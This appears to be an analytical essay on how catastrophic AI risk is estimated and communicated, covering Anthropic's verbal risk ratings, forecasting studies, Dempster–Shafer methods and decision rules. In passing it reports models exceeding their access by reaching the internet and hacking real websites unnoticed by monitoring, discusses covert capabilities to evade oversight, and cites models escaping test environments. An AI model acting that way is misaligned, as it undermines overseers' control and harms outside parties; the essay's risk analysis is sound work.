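In the United States, a 2022 law required an assessment of global catastrophic risks. The research organisation RAND published one for the Department of Homeland Security in 2024, covering AI, asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and sudden climate change. RAND had no physical record for AI like those of past eruptions and impacts, and did not calculate a probability for it. It treated AI largely as a factor that could make other catastrophes more likely, for example by helping someone create a pathogen.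 Adding a separate probability for AI to the one for pandemics would therefore count some disasters twice.

The International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts with the backing of about 30 countries, came out in February 2026. It contains many measurements of what AI systems can do, but it gives no probability that people will lose control of AI, noting only that experts disagree widely. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, had put the chance of a catastrophe at 20 percent in 2023. A report on behalf of so many governments and experts could hardly adopt one person's estimate, even the chair's, so the missing figure doesn't suggest that he had stopped believing in the risk.

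### "Very low" and "low"

Anthropic's assessments show that a company can report a change in risk without giving a number. In a pilot report in October 2025, Anthropic judged the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that led to catastrophe to be "very low, but not completely negligible". In February 2026, it called the same risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". For a later and much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic still described the risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models. Because Anthropic didn't publish a range for "very low", readers couldn't tell whether the risk had risen by a tenth or tenfold.

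The company itself confused two of the terms. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its document on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had called the risk from misalignment "low" when a later section called it "very low". (Misalignment means that a model's reasoning or behaviour conflicts with what its developers intend.)

Seven weeks later, on 14 August, Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report that raised its official rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic then also changed its rating for known types of chemical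 and biological weapons, and that neither rating went above "low".

Anthropic attributed the change in its misalignment rating to "increased uncertainty" after recent incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, examines the argument claim by claim and finds that it leads to "very low", which the company then raised to "low" because it was less sure of the claims. American intelligence analysts have to keep likelihood and confidence separate, but Anthropic combined them in one word. It had a respectable reason, since greater uncertainty can raise the average risk, as it did for nuclear reactors. But readers can't tell from the word alone whether the likelihood or the confidence changed.

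#### The reasoning behind the rating

The August report does contain a formula. Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: known, unknown and pervasive (it would appear in a wide range of situations), and unknown and context-dependent (it would appear only in particular ones). For each kind, the risk is the probability that it occurs, multiplied by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) collects the ratings:

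| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, rated together with harm | Rated with probability | Low |

Only the "high" rating in the first row is an observation, because Anthropic has seen its models misbehave in these ways. The other ratings are judgments supported by tests and experience with earlier models. The formula organises the argument but doesn't produce a result, because ratings such as "very low" and "somewhat low" can't be multiplied.

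Most of the ratings also depend on the single claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false, which nuclear engineers would call a common-cause failure.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that if the claim is true, there is a 1 percent chance of pervasive misalignment and safeguards would miss it 10 percent of the time, so the chance of disaster is 0.1 percent. If the claim is false, suppose the figures are 10 and 90 percent, so the chance is 9 percent. Someone who is 95 percent sure of the claim should then put the overall risk at about 0.55 percent (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 9). More than four-fifths of that comes from the possibility that the claim is false. On these numbers, reducing the doubt about covert capabilities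 would matter far more than improving any other part of the argument.

#### Evidence against a rating

A catastrophe would be strong evidence against a "very low" risk rating, but it would come too late to be useful. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview therefore includes a section on observations that could change its assessment. Smaller failures can also test individual claims. Anthropic argues that it would notice serious misbehaviour because it monitors its models. Mowshowitz replies that in one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to check. This is good evidence against Anthropic's claim about its monitoring, though it doesn't show that the models were hiding anything.

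Outside reviewers have challenged the ratings too. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed two of Anthropic's assessments from early 2026. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but considered several of the supporting claims weak. It added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

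A few weeks without an incident provide almost no direct evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. If that chance were 10 percent a year, five weeks would still pass without a catastrophe about 99 percent of the time. Those weeks provide better evidence about minor incidents, which a dangerous model would probably cause more often.

The second review concerned the risk from models that automate research. Anthropic had again rated this risk "very low", but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. METR could criticize the reasoning without a percentage, but a verbal rating makes it hard to say how far off the conclusion is.

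### The prospectus

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October 2026. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic warns in the prospectus that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the full sentence.

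The sentence gives no probability, and it attributes the concern to people inside and outside the company rather than presenting it as Anthropic's own view. It also applies only to AI without appropriate safeguards, so to judge the risk, readers would need to know how likely the safeguards are to fail. Anthropic acknowledges elsewhere in the prospectus that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have already got around some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

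Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, cites Dario Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent alongside the filing, but describes it as the chance that AI destroys humanity. Amodei's estimate was for a broader outcome.

American securities law doesn't require companies to quantify AI risks. In 1988 the Supreme Court held, in *Basic v. Levinson*, that whether an uncertain event matters to investors depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A company has to weigh both when deciding what to disclose, but it can describe the risk in words. Anthropic also has a reason to avoid figures, since a plaintiff could make more use of "10 percent" than of "could". It warns investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

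Anthropic gives numbers for risks it can quantify, such as about $750 billion in computing commitments. For the largest disasters, it warns that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover the losses.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warning in its prospectus. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion in November and that the share price rose 17 percent on the first day. Even a buyer who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent has no reason to keep the money in a bank instead, since extinction would make both investments worthless. The share price is therefore a poor guide to the probability of extinction, as an insurance premium would be.

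### Proposals for risk thresholds

Several researchers want AI developers to use numbers, as nuclear regulators do. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider limits on risk itself, such as a government or company rule that a model must not add more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. They don't think risk estimates are reliable enough for such a limit to settle decisions by itself. They recommend using it to choose capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that a developer can test for, and basing decisions mainly on those.

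Companies already use capability thresholds. One of Anthropic's is crossed when AI has doubled the pace of research progress compared with the rate before AI assistance. Koessler and colleagues would have the company justify that level by linking it to an amount of risk that someone considers acceptable. At present, outsiders can check whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they can't tell how much risk the company was willing to accept when setting it.

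Stating its risk limits as numbers wouldn't force a company to respect them. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. With a numerical limit, a company could instead keep the limit and lower its estimate of the risk, which outsiders might find harder to notice.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, proposes a way to produce the estimates. As in the reactor study, assessors trace paths from a source of danger to the final harm. They place the likelihood and severity of each path in numerical bands and record their evidence and assumptions. Without failure counts like those for reactor parts, they will have to rely on judgment for many of the steps.

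### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Misuse by criminals is easier to model than loss of control, because people already commit cybercrimes and investigators have records of them. Barrett, Murray and colleagues, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), built nine models of different attacks. Each starts from the situation without AI and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. To estimate those changes, the researchers showed human experts, and language models standing in for experts, how AI systems scored on hacking tests. They asked what such scores would mean for real attacks and combined the answers by simulation.

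An invented example with the same structure shows where the numbers come from:

| Link in the chain | Without AI | With AI | Basis for the first figure | Basis for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | Partly measured, from investigations | Judged |
| Attacks per group each year | 20 | 30 | Partly measured, from incident reports | Judged |
| Attacks that succeed | 5% | 8% | Partly measured, but victims hide some attacks | Judged, from scores on hacking tests |
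| Damage per success | $500,000 | $500,000 | Measured, from insurance claims | Judged to be zero |
| Total damage a year | $50 million | $144 million | Calculated | Calculated |

The AI system's scores on hacking tests are also measured, but they aren't success rates against real companies, whose staff notice intruders and repair their systems. An expert has to estimate the success rate from the score, and the result depends heavily on that estimate. If AI raised each of the first three links by half as much as the experts thought, the total would be about $89 million, and if it raised each by twice as much, about $308 million.

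Unlike a p(doom), these judgments can be checked against evidence fairly soon. If the model predicts 288 successful attacks a year and investigators find 110, researchers can look into whether the experts overestimated the effect of AI or the investigators missed many attacks. The model does not cover a disaster far larger than any past attack, which would require extrapolation.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) for the yearly chance that people cause an epidemic, deliberately or by accident, that kills more than 100,000. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent on the assumption that AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell to 0.4 percent if AI models also had safeguards and orders for synthetic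 DNA had to be screened. The increase from 0.3 to 1.5 percent amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, which an official could compare with the cost of the safeguards.

Tests can measure an AI model's skill in virology, but forecasters have to judge how that skill affects the risk of an epidemic. Most participants had expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but tests suggested that a model had already done so by April 2025. The forecasters learned of that mistake within months, but it could take them much longer to learn whether 1.5 percent was right. A decade without such an epidemic would be 86 percent likely if the yearly risk were 1.5 percent and 97 percent likely if it were 0.3 percent, so ten years without one would barely help to show which estimate was closer.

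## Ways to state an AI risk estimate

The specialists who estimated epidemic risk gave separate figures for the risk with and without safeguards. An official deciding whether to pay for the safeguards can compare those figures. A single estimate such as "a 10 percent chance of doom" would not help with that decision, even if it were accurate, because it does not show how much the safeguards would reduce the risk.

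*Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) distinguishes three purposes for risk estimates. For prediction, the figure has to be close to the true probability, because someone will multiply it by the size of a loss to get the expected loss. For setting priorities, it is enough to know which of two risks is more likely. For coordination, people only need a figure they can all accept for now, such as an upper or lower limit.

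A figure can cause problems when people use it for a purpose it was not designed for. In 2011 Martin Hellman, who studies nuclear deterrence, put the risk of nuclear war in the next century at 10 percent. He took this from the low end of his earlier estimate for a single type of crisis. According to Rowe and Beard, he assumed that a low figure would make international action easier to coordinate. A government that used his 10 percent in a cost-benefit analysis would be treating a deliberate underestimate as a best guess. Evan Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" is also a lower limit. It drew attention to the danger whether he meant 11 percent or 40, but an analyst weighing costs and benefits would need to know which.

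### What each format can do

| Format | Example (invented figures) | Decision it can serve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single figure | 3% by 2036 | Comparing a measure's cost with the expected harm | Hides how much evidence supports it |
| Range | 0.1–10% | Checking whether a measure is worthwhile at both ends | Readers may pick the end they prefer |
| Probability with confidence | 3%, low confidence | Acting now or paying for more research | "Low" may have no fixed meaning |
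| Phrase with its band | Very unlikely (5–20%) | Briefing a mixed audience | Bands are too wide for small risks |
| Conditional probability | 5% if companies release this capability without that safeguard | Preparing for a release | Doesn't show what the safeguard would change |
| Change in risk | The safeguard cuts the risk from 5% to 3% | Whether to require the safeguard | Hard to estimate and to check |
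| Ranking | Loss of control ranks above fraud | What to study first | Doesn't show how much to spend |
| Scenario without a number | An AI agent disables a power grid | Emergency planning | Can't be weighed against a cost |

A single figure can hide enormous disagreement. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 quantified claims about threats to humanity. Two of the claims were estimates of the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza. They were based on the same simple model but differed by a factor of more than ten million.

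A range shows some of that disagreement, and it may be all an official needs. *High level overview on how to go about estimating p(doom)* recommends starting with the probability at which the decision would change. For a rule that costs $10 billion and halves the chance of a $10 trillion disaster, that probability is 0.2 percent. If the estimates run from 0.5 to 10 percent, the official can adopt the rule without settling who is right. If they run from 0.01 to 10 percent, the official can't decide from the range alone.

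Readers often misuse wide ranges. Antony Barrett and colleagues put the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.001 to 7 percent, with 90 percent confidence. Rowe and Beard worry that policymakers will conclude from such a range that nobody knows anything and ignore the risk. They argue that an upper end of 7 percent a year is reason enough to pay attention.

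A separate confidence rating shows how firm the evidence is. The UN's climate panel wrote that 1983 to 2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere, and gave this medium confidence. Its confidence ratings combine the quality of the evidence with the agreement among experts. An official can use such a rating to decide whether more research is worth waiting for, but not to calculate an expected loss. The rating is more useful with a statement of how much new information might change the estimate, as Friedman and Zeckhauser proposed for intelligence analysis.

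Phrases help only if the band stands beside them, and Directive 203's bands are too wide to distinguish small risks.

#### Conditions and causes

People can easily mistake a conditional probability for the effect of a policy. In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's blog, AI Snake Oil, Malcolm Sharpe pointed out that policymakers need to estimate what an intervention would cause, and that it is unclear how a p(doom) accounts for this.

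Suppose governments are likely to pause AI development only after a frightening incident, and that a pause always halves the risk. All the figures here are invented:

| | Frightening incident (20% likely) | No such incident (80% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments pause | 90% | 5% |
| Risk of catastrophe without a pause | 20% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe with a pause | 10% | 1% |

A forecaster who accepts these figures should give an 8.4 percent chance of catastrophe if governments pause and 2.5 percent if they don't. The first figure is higher because pauses mostly happen when the danger is already high, so an official would be wrong to conclude from it that pausing more than triples the risk. To learn the effect of a pause, the official has to ask how likely catastrophe is in the same situation with and without one.

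Anyone giving an estimate should also state which policies they assume. Beard and colleagues generally assume that people will keep reducing risks about as much as they did at the time of the estimate.

#### Rankings and scenarios

Rankings need less precision, but they have to account for likelihood. Rowe and Beard note that a ranking by worst outcome alone would rank all extinction risks equally, however much their probabilities differ.

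Scenarios without numbers can show how a disaster might happen and where someone could interrupt it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* defends putting probabilities on unique events, but argues that policymakers gain more from learning about precursors and scenarios to avoid than from the exact spread of p(doom) forecasts. Rowe and Beard add that an overconfident number can lead to a worse decision than no number. A hospital can plan for a week without power using only a scenario, but a finance ministry choosing between that plan and flood defences will want at least a rough likelihood.

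### Belief and plausibility

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants experts to report more than a probability. He defines belief as the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility as 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. In his example, one face of a six-sided die certainly has a star, two are certainly blank, and the other three are unknown. Belief in a star is therefore 1/6, and plausibility is 4/6. Lohn writes this as three numbers that add up to 1: 1/6 for, 2/6 against and 3/6 unknown, or ignorance.

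These measures come from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical method for combining evidence from several sources. Suppose a witness who is 80 percent reliable names a suspect. Belief in the suspect's guilt is then 0.8, but the other 0.2 isn't evidence of innocence, because an unreliable witness may still have named the right person.

Lohn applies the method to two imaginary experts who are 15 and 20 percent confident that AI will cause a catastrophe. The result depends on what the remaining 85 and 80 percent mean.

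If both experts assign the remainder to ignorance, neither has evidence against a catastrophe. Their combined belief in a catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32, higher than either expert's figure, and its plausibility is 1.

If the remainder of each expert's weight is evidence against a catastrophe, the two experts agree on a catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and agree against one with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so belief and plausibility are both 0.03 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 0.042. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so belief is 0.03 and plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

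Lohn also considers an analyst who treats each expert as only 30 percent reliable:

| Meaning of the remainder | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
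| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable and using the same evidence | Logarithmic pooling, a kind of average | 0.052 | 0.75 |

The 0.042 is lower than either expert's estimate because Dempster's rule here treats any figure below 50 percent as evidence against a catastrophe. That would be wrong for experts who began with a much lower figure. If both started at 1 percent and independent evidence raised their estimates to 15 and 20 percent, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives a combined probability of about 81 percent. An analyst therefore has to know the experts' starting estimates before combining their current ones.

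The rule gives an even stranger result for the 2023 study of disagreement about AI, in which the sceptics initially estimated the risk at 0.1 percent and the concerned participants at 25 percent. If the remaining 99.9 percent and 75 percent both count as evidence against catastrophe, adding the concerned group's estimate to the sceptics' lowers the result from 0.1 percent to 0.03 percent.

Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, describe a well-known case of conflicting evidence. One doctor is 99 percent sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99 percent sure of concussion, and each gives a 1 percent chance of a brain tumour. Dempster's rule gives a tumour a belief of 1, because it is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible. Yager's rule gives a tumour a belief of 0.0001 and assigns the rest to ignorance.

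Sentz and Ferson stress that both rules also require independent sources. AI experts read many of the same papers and often work together, so counting each expert's opinion as separate evidence would exaggerate what they collectively know. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for such cases.

Lohn concedes that the different methods can produce "strange and varied outcomes" and that belief and plausibility, like probability, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable". Experts might estimate belief and plausibility less accurately than probability, because they have had less practice with them. He also expects some "alarmingly large plausibility numbers". A plausibility of 1 means only that nobody has evidence against an outcome, which is true of many dangers that nobody has studied.

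The strongest part of the proposal is two questions he wants officials to add when they ask for a probability: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? He shows that the sceptics and the concerned group, who were never asked these questions, could in principle have had the same belief in a catastrophe, 0.0005, and disagreed only about the evidence against it. Officials can get useful answers to both questions in words, without combining any numbers.

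#### Converting back to a probability

Many decisions still require a probability. Lohn calculates it as C ÷ (C + N), where C is the evidence for a catastrophe and N is the evidence against it. For the die, this gives 1/3. The formula leaves out the unknown part, which amounts to assuming that it resembles the known part.

Cuzzolin (2022), in *The intersection probability*, calls this the relative belief and describes alternatives. The pignistic probability splits the ignorance equally between the possible outcomes. Relative plausibility divides each outcome's plausibility by the total for all outcomes. Applied to Lohn's examples, they give very different answers:

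| Evidence | Lohn's formula | Ignorance split equally | Relative plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 33% | 42% | 44% |
| Two experts, remainder against, Yager's rule | 4% | 18% | 25% |
| Two experts, remainder unknown | 100% | 66% | 60% |

Lohn's formula fails badly in the last row because it makes a catastrophe certain whenever there is no evidence against it, even if the evidence for it is only 0.001. Lohn says that ignorance works like a starting probability of 50 percent, but combining the evidence with that probability under Dempster's rule gives the relative plausibility, not the result of his formula.

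The alternatives have weaknesses too. In *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, Denœux (2018) points out that an equal split of probability depends on how someone lists the outcomes. Someone who knows nothing about the risk would give "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" 50 percent each. Dividing catastrophe into extinction and permanent loss of control would raise its total to two-thirds, although nobody has learned anything. Denœux also knew of no argument for basing decisions on relative plausibility.

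### Deciding without a single probability

Another approach is to keep several probabilities without choosing between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each hold one precise view. If the members' estimates run from 0.1 to 10 percent, that range describes the state of belief, but it does not mean that the true figure is probably in the middle.

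An experiment by Daniel Ellsberg suggests that people do think this way. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, as if blue were less likely than red. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if blue were more likely. No single probability for blue fits both choices, but a range from 0 to 2/3 fits them if people also dislike unknown odds.

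Philosophers disagree about whether such ranges are rational. Elga, in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, objects that they can lead to bad decisions when choices come one after another. Suppose one bet wins $15 if an event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Yet someone who puts the event's probability anywhere between 10 and 80 percent, and judges each bet by the least favorable probability in that range, will refuse both. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga has not established his conclusion.

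Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* examines a more practical difficulty, belief inertia. If the committee includes members who start arbitrarily close to 0 and to 100 percent, no finite amount of evidence will narrow the range. To avoid this, someone has to exclude extreme views at the outset, and people disagree about which views on AI are extreme.

Officials also need a rule for choosing when the committee disagrees. Suppose the estimates run from 0.12 to 20 percent, where the sceptics and the concerned group ended in the 2023 study. Two invented measures would each halve the chance of a $10 trillion disaster:

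| | Safety rule | Drastic restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10 billion | $600 billion |
| Net benefit if the risk is 0.12% | −$4 billion | −$594 billion |
| Net benefit if the risk is 20% | $990 billion | $400 billion |
| Maximin | Adopt | Adopt |
| Minimax regret | Adopt | Reject |

Maximin considers only the worst case, here a 20 percent risk, and favours both measures. Minimax regret compares how much worse each choice could turn out than the alternative. That difference could be as much as $594 billion for adopting the restriction and $400 billion for rejecting it, so minimax regret favours rejecting it. Both methods favour the safety rule, and officials can adopt it without agreeing on the risk.

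The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases, and a more pessimistic official puts more weight on the worst case. The rule favours the drastic restriction if the worst case gets more than about 60 percent of the weight. But choosing a weight amounts to choosing a probability, because putting 60 percent of the weight on a 20 percent risk and the rest on a 0.12 percent risk is the same as believing the risk is about 12 percent, which is where the restriction breaks even.

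Minimax regret can also give odd results. In an example of Denœux's about choosing shares, adding an option switches the recommendation from one existing company to another, rather than to the new option. Bradley applied imprecise probabilities to climate policy and called the conclusions "largely negative", because decisions under such severe uncertainty are inevitably difficult. Decision rules work best for cheap measures against large risks. For expensive measures, the choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of probability.

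### A rewritten estimate

Suppose a government is deciding whether to require independent testing of AI systems that can carry out AI research without human direction. An adviser tells the minister that there is "a 10 percent chance of doom". The statement below gives the minister more to work with. **All its figures are illustrative, and so is the panel.**

| Element | Statement |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide whether to require independent testing before release |
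| Outcome | AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years |
| Period | The deaths occur by the end of 2036 |
| Estimate | 10% under current rules, the average of 20 specialists' estimates |
| Conditions | 18% if companies release such systems, which the panel considers 50% likely, and 2% if they don't |
| Effect of the policy | Testing would cut the 18% to 12%, and so the overall risk from 10% to 7% |
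| Range | Individual estimates run from 0.1 to 40%, and the middle half from 1 to 15% |
| Evidence for | Current models have escaped test environments and gained access to outside systems |
| Evidence against | None of these incidents caused mass deaths, and developers can correct many faults before release |
| Confidence | Low. The step from current incidents to mass deaths rests on judgment |
| Dissent | Five of the 20 put the risk below 1%, because they expect smaller accidents to prompt new rules in time |
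| What would change it | A six-month inspection has a 25% chance of finding that models deliberately evade oversight. The estimate would then rise to 22%, and otherwise fall to 6% |

The figures have to be consistent. The average of 18 and 2 percent is 10, and with testing the average of 12 and 2 is 7. The estimates the panel would give after each possible inspection result, weighted by the probability of that result, also average to its current estimate, since 0.25 × 22 + 0.75 × 6 = 10. If they didn't, the panel would already expect to revise its estimate in a particular direction.

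Baum (2020) argues in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* that the probability depends on how severe an event has to be to count. Extinction would therefore need a separate, lower estimate.

The minister can now question the parts separately. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, so a cut of 3 percentage points would prevent at least 24 million expected deaths. A dissenter who puts the risk at 0.1 percent, but agrees that testing would remove three-tenths of it, should still expect testing to prevent 240,000 deaths. Either figure could justify a fairly expensive testing programme. If the dissenters think testing would achieve nothing, the minister should ask them why before asking anyone for a better risk estimate.

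## What made numbers acceptable, and whether AI estimates qualify

A minister with a careful estimate still has to persuade others that it is an acceptable basis for a public decision. People accept risk figures from weather forecasters, cardiologists, hurricane modellers and nuclear engineers, but much less often from intelligence analysts and terrorism modellers. The table compares these cases on six conditions that might explain the difference.

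| Number | Did people accept it? | Outcomes to check it against | Could outsiders inspect the method? | Independent review | Decision that uses it | Who pays for errors | Role of a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain | Yes | Daily | Partly | Yes, of the record | Each user's own | Users | None |
| Heart-risk score | Yes | Thousands of patients over ten years | Yes | Yes | Whether to offer a statin | Patients, who can refuse | None |
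| Hospital survival estimate | Doctors received it but acted no differently | Within 180 days | Yes | A trial tested its effect | None fixed | Patients | None |
| Hurricane model | Yes | Claims after each storm, but none for the largest losses | Yes, by official reviewers | Yes | Premiums and reinsurance | Insurers and homeowners | Hurricane Andrew won insurers over |
| RMS five-year forecast | By insurers, not by Florida | After five years | Barely | Yes | Premiums and reinsurance | Insurers and homeowners | Followed two destructive seasons |
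| Frequency of terrorist attacks | Not enough for insurers to do without a backstop | Very few attacks | Partly | Little | Premiums | Insurers, then taxpayers | September 2001 made insurers withdraw |
| Reactor accident risk | Yes, alongside fixed safety margins | Many failed parts, few meltdowns | Yes | Yes | Safety goals and licence changes | People near the plant | Three Mile Island revived the method |
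| Intelligence judgment | Rarely as a number | Often soon, but agencies seldom kept score | Only inside government | Mostly after failures | Varies | Soldiers and the public | Iraq led to defined words |

Every number that people accepted was at least partly testable against events. Nuclear regulators, for example, had hardly any meltdowns to count, but they had plenty of failed pumps and valves. A good record did not guarantee acceptance, though, as the hospital survival estimates show.

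The other conditions have clearer exceptions. Rain forecasters relied partly on judgment they couldn't fully explain. Insurers adopted catastrophe models about three years before Florida set up its commission to review them. A defined use for the number helped cardiologists, but insurers didn't trust terrorism estimates even though they had the same use for them as for hurricane estimates. Insurers would also have paid for their mistakes in both cases, so that doesn't explain the difference either.

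Disasters had mixed effects on trust. Hurricane Andrew and Three Mile Island increased it because people could compare each event with a previously published calculation. The September 2001 attacks destroyed it because insurers had no such calculation.

The accepted numbers were all partly checkable, and someone needed them. This is a hypothesis based on only eight cases, and intelligence doesn't fit it. Many intelligence judgments can be checked against events within a year, and presidents need them, yet analysts have mostly expressed them in words rather than numbers.

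### Numbers as a defence

One explanation is that intelligence analysts have had less need to defend themselves against outsiders. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality*, argues that officials turn to calculation when people distrust them. His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which planned the country's water projects. In his chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, he writes that early in the twentieth century people usually accepted the Corps' figures on its authority, so it had little need for standard methods. Around 1940, electricity companies and railways began to attack the figures. Standard rules for weighing costs against benefits gave the Corps public evidence that it chose projects fairly.

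Porter describes this kind of objectivity as "the use of rules to confine and tame the personal and subjective". That description fits the Atomic Energy Commission, which promised a new reactor study after a senator asked for one it had withheld. It also fits Florida, where consumers and insurers distrusted each other's motives. It doesn't fit the insurers who adopted catastrophe models after Hurricane Andrew, because they feared bankruptcy, not critics.

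Porter's account suggests why a p(doom) is of so little use to officials. A rule protects an official because anyone who applied it would get the same answer, but a p(doom) varies from person to person. If a government restricted AI because of Evan Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10 percent", its only answer to critics would be that Hubinger believes it. A limit of 10²⁶ training operations is much easier to defend, although it doesn't measure the probability of catastrophe.

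Standard calculations don't end political disputes. *In Numbers We Trust*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of Porter's work, notes that the limits of quantification became clear when powerful interests such as the railways opposed the Corps' projects. But officials can do worse when they don't collect data. The review blames Britain's "mad cow" epidemic largely on a complacent government, which had failed to set up a database of affected cattle and herds.

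A defensible calculation may still be useless to the people who have to decide. Cash, Clark, Alcock and colleagues studied scientific advice on water, farming, fisheries and El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that changes rainfall. They argue that advice has to be credible, relevant to the decision (which they call salience) and fairly produced (legitimacy), all at once and for several audiences that judge these qualities differently. The hospital survival estimates were credible, but no decision depended on them. RMS's hurricane forecast was highly relevant to insurers, but Florida's reviewers questioned how the company had chosen its scientists.

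Cash and colleagues add that improving one of these qualities can weaken another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the report endorses no particular policy. Those limits probably make it easier for rival governments to accept the report as fair, but they also make it less useful to a minister who has to choose a policy.

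### The chance of rain

Weather forecasters once had the same problem with words as Sherman Kent. In *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, Stallard complained that some of his colleagues at the US Weather Bureau said "chance" when they meant 50 percent and others when they meant less than 20. He also thought forecasters too often predicted simply "rain" or "no rain" to avoid criticism, even when they couldn't do so accurately. Here criticism drove officials away from probabilities, the opposite of the effect Porter describes.

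In 1965 a regional director of the U.S. Weather Bureau asked staff for "enthusiastic support" in testing probability forecasts, but admitted that many questions remained. That year the bureau began publishing rain probabilities nationwide, defining rain as at least a hundredth of an inch. *Probability forecasting in meteorology* describes weather forecasting as unique because researchers have since evaluated very large sets of these forecasts in detail.

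Daily feedback makes rain forecasts easy to evaluate. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain on 100 days, it should rain on about 30 of them, and the count will fall between 21 and 39 about 95 percent of the time. If it actually rains on half the days to which a bureau gives a 30 percent chance, the bureau will find out within a year or two. Checking an estimated yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 the same way would take thousands of years.

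The number also lets people with different needs make different decisions. A builder who can protect $1,000 worth of fresh concrete for $200 should do so when the chance of rain is above 20 percent. Someone hanging out washing might ignore anything below 50 percent. A forecaster who says only "rain" or "no rain" imposes one threshold on both. For AI catastrophe, a government has to impose one threshold on everybody, so it needs people to accept both the number and the threshold.

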